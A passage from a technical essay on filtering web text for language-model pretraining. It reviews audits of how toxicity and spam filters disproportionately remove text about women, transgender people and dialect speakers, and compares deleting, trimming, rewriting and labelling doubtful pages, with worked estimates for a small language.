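Outsiders can test these filters because their developers published them. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful text. They found eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked addresses and human review. The reports for ten models or model families, among them GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any approach. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but gives few details. The review covers reports only to about the end of 2024, so it doesn't include fuller ones such as Olmo 3's.

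Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentioned people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. In both groups, the list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate for men, but its removal rates were higher for Westerners than for the second group.

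The study's preprint, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), helps explain the difference between women and men. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation was not among the five most common in the sample. Some matches were mistakes. One of the word list's most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and a separate list of slurs often matched the phrase "married to".

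Two quality classifiers had the opposite effect. One, which used web pages linked from Reddit as its reference set, removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It was also a poor safety filter, since it kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged but only 55% of sentences overall.

### The June 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to more identities. They started from 102,727 English pages and extracted sentences that mention a gender, a nationality or a person whose details they could look up. They then ran four training-data filters on the sentences: C4's word list, a list of slurs, the toxicity classifier from Dolma, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each filter flagged:

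| Sentences that mention | C4's word list | Slur list | Dolma's classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

Among the training-data filters, only the C4 list flagged transgender people much more often than cisgender people. Three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use, also did so. The audit describes a general pattern of filters erasing marginalised groups, but most of the evidence on training-data filters comes from the C4 list.

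According to the paper's method, the 76.8% is a share of only the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter had flagged, not of everything written about them. Rates calculated this way can differ between groups even when the list flags both groups' sentences at the same rate. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and the list flags 50 of each. If the other filters flag 53 more sentences about cisgender people but only 15 more about transgender people, the list's rates are 50/103, or 48.5%, and 50/65, or 76.9%, which are almost exactly the published figures.

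The published rates don't quite fit the paper's description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four rates in each row would add up to at least 100%, but those for cisgender people add up to 77%. The paper's sentence totals are also inconsistent, so it is unclear exactly which sentences the rates describe.

The earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier provides a check on the result for women, because it counted all mentions and still found that the C4 list removed more mentions of women than of men. Nobody has published a similar count for transgender people. The Central American figure is the least certain, because the paper doesn't give the size of each regional group and a region needed only 50 sentences to qualify. A list of sexual words that flags 99.3% of a group's sentences has probably found adult advertising, perhaps many copies from a few sites.

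Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. Some of their reasons are convincing. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, but one student would keep it for people who have warts.

But the 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. The sample therefore probably has too few clear cases. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students were also weighing the social costs of keeping or removing a text, not judging whether it was spam.

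### An escort advertisement

One sentence in the audit reads: "Our call girls in Hyderabad are professional, attractive and provide exceptional service." All four filters passed it, but all three guardrails flagged it. One student would keep it because, without it, "some sex worker could feel unrepresented". The students wanted to keep 22 sentences for reasons like this, and to remove 41 others that they thought treated sex workers as goods.

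From the sentence alone, a developer can't tell whether it came from a small agency's only page or from a program that puts a different city into the same text a thousand times. In the second case it is spam, and a model learns nothing from it about the lives of sex workers in Hyderabad. The developer can check by searching the corpus for the same sentence with other city names.

Even a genuine agency advertisement is written to attract customers. Sex workers are more visible in their own accounts, or on the pages of their unions and health services. Those pages use the term "sex worker". C4's list removes any page that contains the word "sex", so it would keep the advertisement and delete the writing the student was trying to protect.

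### Languages with little web text

In a language with few web pages, spam can outnumber honest writing even if no spammer is interested in the language. Suppose someone machine-translates the same 5,000 casino pages into 100 languages. They would make up 0.05% of the pages in a language with 10 million good pages, but a third in a language with 10,000. Automatically translated adult sites and shops have the same effect.

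Machine-translated text also appears in web data for large languages such as English. Dodge and colleagues found that over a tenth of the patents from C4's largest source came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and that most of these were probably machine translations. They matter little in a corpus of 365 million pages.

Errors in language identification add more junk. Suppose a crawl of a billion pages includes 10,000 in a small language, and the identifier finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly labels one in 100,000 of the other pages as that language, the resulting corpus has 9,000 correct pages and about 10,000 wrong ones. An identifier can therefore be very accurate overall and still produce a corpus that is mostly in the wrong language. The wrong pages may well include a lot of spam, because a list of keywords has no grammar to help identify its language.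 The dialect model made a similar mistake with lists of rappers.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of such corpora. According to Dodge and colleagues, 51 volunteers who spoke 70 languages between them checked whether five public corpora contained the languages they were labeled with, and how good the text was.

Newer corpora use filtering rules adapted to each language, but setting those rules requires clean text in that language. If English words get into a language's list of common words, as happened with FineWeb2's first lists, the filter could pass a page of English navigation menus and reject a real article in the target language.

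### What removal does to a model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing this writing changes a model. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on versions of it without the pages that Perspective rated most toxic. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. They then measured how much the filtering raised the models' loss on text by and about different groups.

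Without the extra filtering, the model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was nearly identical, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than sentences about European Americans, but filtering raised its loss most on those about Hispanic Americans. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than White-aligned tweets, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

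The strictest filter also made the model worse in general. It performed about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with less than a third of the parameters. Welbl and colleagues didn't train a model on a random 22% of C4 for comparison, so some of the damage could come from having less text, though that wouldn't easily explain why some groups were affected more than others.

The filtered model had a higher loss on African American English but appeared less likely to respond to it with abuse. When the prompt was a tweet in that dialect, human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 with the strictest filter. For White-aligned tweets, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The samples were small, with 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

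Filtering also made Perspective's toxicity scores a less reliable measure of the model. Under the strictest filtering, 30% of the model's continuations that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters found most of the high-scoring continuations harmless. A developer who kept filtering until the score reached zero would therefore remove harmless text about gay people.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar side effects when they made GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining. One method of steering the output multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, which correspond to loss increases of about 0.7 and 1.5. In a test of another method, the model's perplexity on African American English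 was about three times that on White-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times with the strongest steering.

They blame the examples used to train toxicity classifiers. People who label comments often misjudge African American English as toxic, and abusive comments frequently mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. Dolma's toxicity classifier was trained on comments published by the same organisation, Jigsaw.

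Both studies used base models from 2021 or earlier and removed or suppressed toxic text, not spam. They show that filters can make a model worse at predicting particular groups' language, but they don't show what happens in a modern assistant after post-training, or whether removing a group's pages worsens the assistant's advice to that group's members.

### Counting a group's losses

A developer can fill in the table at the start of this section for a real filter. The sample has to come from the unfiltered crawl. Dialect models and keyword searches also collect spam, so they shouldn't be the only sources of the community's pages. A list of sites that members of the community know and use is a better starting point, although it will miss obscure sites. To estimate the community's spam rate as well, the developer needs a broader sample, such as all pages in the community's language.

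People who know the community then label each page as good or spam, without seeing the filter's decisions. Two people should label some of the pages, to show how often labelers disagree. The sample can be small. With 200 good pages from each group, error rates of 2% and 15% would mean about 4 and 30 wrongful removals, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance.

If a group has few enough pages, people could read them all instead of using a filter. At 30 seconds a page, the 20,000 community pages in the example would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. The million mainstream pages would take 50 times as long.

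## Choosing whether to delete, trim, rewrite or label doubtful text

Many doubtful pages contain something worth keeping. A news article may have lottery slogans above and below it, and a page about contraception may look like adult advertising to a filter. A developer has four options for such a page:

| Option | What stays in the corpus | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the page | nothing | good text goes with the bad |
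| Trim it | the lines or tokens that pass | fluent spam stays |
| Rewrite it | the content, in a model's words | the writer's language changes, and spam reads better |
| Label it | everything, with a marker | the model still trains on the spam |

Deletion is the simplest option, and most corpora rely on it. The evidence for trimming, rewriting and labelling comes mainly from experiments on toxic text, medical text or poor writing in general, so developers have to judge how well it applies to spam.

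### Trimming lines

Line-level filtering judges each line of a page separately. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini describe any fault it found in each line of 20,000 pages from FineWeb. After they merged and checked the descriptions, 86% of the lines counted as clean. The rest included formatting errors (4.0%), bibliographic references (2.7%), promotion and spam (2.2%) and menus (1.0%). All these lines had passed FineWeb's own filters.

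The researchers trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to score every line in a sample of 15 million pages. Dropping lines that scored below 0.5 removed 8% of lines, and dropping those below 0.9 removed 25%. GPT-4o mini had flagged only 14% of lines, so at least two fifths of what the stricter cutoff removed was probably clean.

Henriksson and colleagues then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, five on each version of the text. Models trained on either trimmed version needed about a third less training to match the best HellaSwag score of the models trained on untrimmed text. The final advantage was small, and even the better models scored only about 31% on a test where guessing gets 25%. The researchers did not compare trimming with deleting whole pages or removing lines at random, so a cruder method might have achieved some of the same gain.

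The classifier scores each line without using the surrounding lines. One of its highest-scoring lines begins "I loved the way this shirt looked", which could come from an honest review or a paid one. Its lowest-scoring lines include a patent number and a list of photo tags. A filter like this should remove slogans and boilerplate that appear on their own lines, but it will miss most fluently written promotional text.

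### Trimming tokens

A filter can also work on single tokens. The simplest way is to give each token a weight w in the training loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests two ways to handle flagged tokens. Loss masking gives each flagged token a weight of 0 in the training loss and every other token a weight of 1. The model still receives a flagged slogan as input, but it isn't trained to predict it. Removal is stricter because it replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original.

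In one study, researchers tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than models trained with whole-page filtering. One of their example pages, about growing vegetables in water, shows why. It mentions *E. coli* in one sentence, and a page filter can remove that sentence only by discarding the whole page, while a token filter can remove a few words.

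The difference was largest for models with 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, they predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for whole-page removal.

A developer could build a usable token filter by marking whole pages as spam or good instead of labelling each token. Rathi and Radford took their token labels from patterns inside an existing language model, but classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or pages were only slightly worse. The labels need to be accurate, though, because randomly flipping even a small share of the filter's decisions made filtering much less effective.

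The figure of 7,000 probably doesn't carry over to spam, because medicine has its own vocabulary, while spam shares words such as "free" and "best" with ordinary text. The goal also differs, since a developer who removes casino slogans usually still wants a model that can explain how casinos make money. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that had learned nothing from gambling text might similarly fail to tell a licensed casino from a fraud.

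### Rewriting pages

Rewriting is meant to save pages that have useful content but are poorly written or cluttered. Early methods relied on prompting. WRAP used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia, and ReWire used a 70-billion-parameter model to reason about each page before improving it. ProX makes more limited changes, using a model to write small programs that delete or tidy text.

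Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a rewriting model with only 1 billion parameters. The reward for each rewrite was:

reward = 3 × (quality after − quality before) + meaning + structure + length

Another language model supplies the quality scores. Each of the last three terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a test and 0 if it fails. The three tests require the rewrite to stay close enough to the original in meaning, keep the same format, and be at most 1.25 times as long.

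The researchers trained models on the best tenth of a pool of web pages plus an equal amount of the best rewrites. The table shows average scores over 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy:

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| With WRAP rewrites | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| With ProX edits | 0.196 | 0.290 | 0.357 |
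| With ReWire rewrites | 0.201 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| With RePro rewrites | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |

Adding rewrites doubles the amount of text, so the model repeats each page less often. That doesn't explain the gain from adding rewrites, because doubling the original text with a looser quality threshold did not help the two smaller models. RePro ran up to 87 times as fast as ReWire.

Rewriting is a poor choice for pages that are entirely spam. RePro's rewrites score much higher on DCLM's quality classifier than the originals do. The score needed to reach the top tenth rose from 0.018 for the originals to more than 0.2 for the rewrites, and nearly two thirds of the best rewrites came from pages that the classifier had rejected. Rewriting is meant to improve pages such as a clumsy recipe, but it would presumably improve a clumsy casino page too, which could then pass a filter that had stopped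 the original. Spam filtering should therefore come before rewriting. Even then, rewriting won't remove fluent false claims, most of which survived paraphrasing in the test by Graf and colleagues.

### Whether a rewrite keeps the writer's dialect and view

Yu and Xiong checked how many of a page's key points survived rewriting. RePro preserved 95% of them and omitted up to 92% fewer than the prompting methods did. The test did not measure whether the rewrites kept the writer's style. In a sample of 100 rewrites, the most common change was paraphrasing, which Yu and Xiong describe as a way to fix grammatical errors and make the text more fluent.

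Suppose a writer of African American English writes "he running". Changing this to "he is running" keeps the key point and the format, and adds little length. It hardly affects the measure of meaning and probably raises the quality score. The reward therefore gives the rewriting model a reason to make the change and almost none to keep the dialect. Yu and Xiong acknowledge that rewrites may carry the biases of the model that writes them, but they don't report testing how rewriting affects dialect.

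A writer's opinion is somewhat safer, because reversing it would change the meaning enough to fail the test, but softening it might not. Some projects change the viewpoint on purpose. In *Safety Pretraining*, a model rewrote unsafe pages to explain the harm. It turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The same instructions could turn a sex worker's account of her job into a lesson about its dangers.

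Developers can limit the loss by keeping the original alongside the rewrite. RePro's training mixture kept both only for pages that had already scored well. It included the other pages only as rewrites, though they are the most likely to contain dialect writing that a quality classifier has underrated. Developers can also show a few hundred pairs to members of the community and ask whether each rewrite still sounds like its writer and expresses the same opinion.

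### Labelling pages with their source

Labelling leaves the text unchanged and gives the model information about it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the page itself, so the model could use the name but did not learn to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would learn to work without them.

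A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tasks. Ordinary training gave 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. Selecting better pages with a quality classifier instead gave 56.0%, although all the pages had already passed that classifier once. Gao and colleagues trained only one model for each comparison.

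Dropping the names at the end of training is essential, because a model that saw them throughout scored 28.8% on the harder part of ARC when tested without them, compared with 42.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

The method also worked when the researchers replaced the domain names with meaningless codes. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from identifying which pages share a domain, and the model can learn what a spam domain's pages are like without a warning label. Developers can also include a domain name in the prompt. Starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org made toxic output several times less likely. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's name in the prompt and 53.6% with 4chan's.

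Other labels have given mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but that coarse quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then tested quality scores in steps of a tenth instead of whole numbers. With these finer scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, about the same reduction as with web addresses. Combining the finer scores with web addresses gave no further benefit.

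Fan and colleagues took all the text in their experiment from FineWeb-Edu, which leaves out low-scoring pages. The coarse label could only separate good pages from slightly better ones, so its failure is weak evidence that a label separating spam from honest writing would fail too. In Allen-Zhu and Li's artificial data, a single marker that separated useful text from junk helped a great deal.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models trained on artificial languages worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, though the difference disappeared with longer prompts. People often ask chatbots short questions, so developers who use labels should include short prompts in their tests.

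### Tagging text as good or bad

A tag can record a judgment about the text instead of its source. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to a toxicity classifier. After training, they started every output with the "good" marker, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, although the same classifier assigned the markers and scored the output.

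They ran similar experiments on personal information and on badly formatted code. Deleting the worst documents also reduced unwanted output in all three sets of experiments, but it reduced general ability more than tagging did in the personal information and code experiments. Tags worked best when used from the start of training. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0018 when tags were introduced halfway through, compared with 0.0013 when they were used from the start. The models had only 124 million parameters.

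*Safety Pretraining* extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers scattered a warning token through unsafe pages, at about 5% of positions. While the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and drops the half after which the warning token is most probable. The developers tested how often harmful requests succeeded after safety training and some further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training:

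| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | about 8% |

Adding the warning token only after pretraining gave about 30%. Deleting every doubtful page gave the worst result, which the developers attribute to the model never having seen unsafe text. These tests would not detect casino promotion. Developers who tag spam therefore need a separate test for it, and should also block the tag from appearing in answers.

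### Setting thresholds by topic and language

Each option needs a threshold that determines which text it applies to. A single threshold treats topics unequally, since fashion pages look more like advertising than law pages do. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts pages by topic and format, and found that choosing a mix of topics works well with quality filtering. Ettinger and colleagues found that, at every level of repetition they tried, drawing more heavily on Olmo 3's upper quality bands gave better results than a single cutoff.

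Keeping a fixed share of each topic is risky where spam dominates. Suppose 90% of the pages about gambling are spam and the developer keeps the best 20% of every topic. Even if the filter ranks every good page above every spam page, half of the gambling pages it keeps will be spam. It is safer to label a sample from each topic and choose a threshold that leaves an acceptable spam rate among the pages kept.

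Each language also needs its own thresholds. Gopher's rule against pages with an average word length above ten characters suits English, but it could reject ordinary prose in Greenlandic, where a single word can express a whole phrase. FineWeb2 adjusted for such differences by counting common words separately for each language. A developer can set the limit for each feature by measuring it on text that speakers of the language trust and choosing the value that would remove only 1% or 2% of that text.

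### Estimating how much spam is left

The most direct check is to draw pages at random from the finished corpus and have people read them. If 12 of 1,000 pages are spam, the estimated rate is 1.2%. The uncertainty follows from the sample size n, the observed share p, and z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.7% to 2.1%, so the true rate could be almost twice the estimate. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 percentage points on either side would take about 11,400 pages. If a sample of 1,000 pages contains no spam, the rate could still be about 0.3%.

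Small differences between filters are easy to overrate. If one filter leaves 12 spam pages in a sample of 1,000 and another leaves 20, chance could easily explain the gap. Reviewers' mistakes also affect these counts. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of good pages spam, about five of the 12 pages are actually good.

The developer can use the same sample to estimate spam's share of tokens, by dividing the number of spam tokens, including those in spam lines on good pages, by the total number of tokens in the sample. A random sample from a multilingual corpus may contain very few pages in the corpus's smaller languages, so each of those languages needs its own sample.

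### Searching the whole corpus

A search can find a spam campaign that appears on one page in 100,000, which sampling can miss. The index built by Altemir Marinas and colleagues finds exact phrases and misspelled variants in less than two seconds. Indexing 634 gigabytes of German took nearly eight hours, but 113 megabytes of Swiss German took about 25 seconds, so a developer working with a small language can rebuild the index after every change to the filters. *Safety Pretraining* proposes publishing the number of harmful phrases per million tokens in each category alongside each dataset. Gambling and adult phrases could be reported the same way.

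In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) counted the most frequent strings of ten tokens, which can reveal junk that nobody thought to search for. In C4, one of the most common strings was part of a blog notice, "You can follow any responses to this entry through", which occurred 784,000 times. In OSCAR, another web corpus, a fragment of a comment form that begins "Log Out" occurred 13.6 million times. They also looked for page lengths that were much more common than neighbouring lengths, and found that many of these pages were near copies made from a template.

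Searching the filtered data for phrases already on the blocklist will find almost nothing, however much other spam remains. Developers should set aside some known spam phrases before building the filter, then search only for those. They should also record the share of each group's good pages that the filter removed.

### Training small models as a test

A developer can measure the effect of doubtful text by training small models with it, without it, and with an equal amount of ordinary text in its place. Each version needs several runs (Henriksson and colleagues used five), because chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect. The tests should include benchmarks, unprompted output and questions that invite a recommendation.

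Loss alone is not a sufficient measure. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model trained on 240 billion tokens had lower loss on new text than the one trained with site names, but the two models had the same benchmark scores.

Some tests also can't detect an effect in small models. Rathi and Radford could not use medical exams to test models below 1.8 billion parameters, because even those trained on unfiltered data did too poorly to show a difference. An effect can also reverse with size. WRAP's rewrites slightly helped the model with 400 million parameters and hurt the one with 2.8 billion, and small models tend to gain more from strict filtering than large ones. Training at two or three sizes shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size, although the trend may not continue to the size of the final model.

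### A decision for a small language

Suppose a crawl contains 40,000 pages in a small language. Of these, 16,000 are adult spam, much of it machine-translated, and 24,000 are good pages, including 4,000 with adult advertising in their comments or footers. A filter flags 95% of the spam pages, 90% of the good pages with advertising, and 10% of the other good pages, mostly ones about health and relationships. In total, it flags 20,800 pages, of which 5,600 are good.

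The developer could instead trim lines on every page. Suppose this removes the advertising from 90% of the affected pages and all the text from 90% of the spam pages, but also deletes 500 short good pages. Or the developer could have a model rewrite the flagged text. Suppose the model correctly returns nothing for 80% of the flagged spam and improves the rest.

People could also review the flagged pages. Suppose 12,000 of the flagged spam pages come from 300 domains that publish nothing else. Reviewers read five pages from each of these domains, 1,500 in total, and all of the remaining 8,800 flagged pages. At 30 seconds a page, this takes 86 hours. Marking the advertising on 3,600 good pages takes another minute per page, or 60 hours. The reviewers misjudge 2% of the pages they read individually.

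| Option | Good pages kept | Good pages that still carry advertising | Spam pages left | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged pages | 18,400 | 400 | 800 | none |
| Trim lines on all pages | 23,500 | 400 | 1,600 | about 50 hours to label lines for training |
| Rewrite flagged pages | 24,000 (5,600 in a model's words) | 400 | 3,840 | a model that writes the language well |
| Label flagged pages | 24,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 (800 unlabelled) | more training time |
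| Review flagged pages and trim by hand | about 23,900 | 400 | about 860 | 146 hours |

These invented numbers illustrate how the options compare. Deletion leaves the fewest spam pages but loses nearly a quarter of the good ones, including many of the pages on sexual health. Labelling keeps every page, but two fifths of the pages the model trains on in this language would be spam. Rewriting has the least certain result, because language models write less well in small languages and could replace local usage with wording closer to a translation.

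Review is the best choice here if the developer can pay people who know the language for about a month of work. It keeps about 5,500 more good pages than deletion does, and spam makes up 3.5% of the result instead of 4.2%. Most of the remaining spam is on pages the filter never flagged, and reading all 19,200 of them would take another 160 hours.

If the developer has only two days, they could check just the 300 domains, which takes about 12.5 hours, and delete the spam from them. The other 8,800 flagged pages could stay in the corpus with a label. This would keep all 24,000 good pages and leave 4,000 spam pages, 3,200 of them labelled. It is a reasonable compromise if the model will also train on plenty of text in other languages, but if it trains mainly on this language, about one in seven of its training pages would still be spam.
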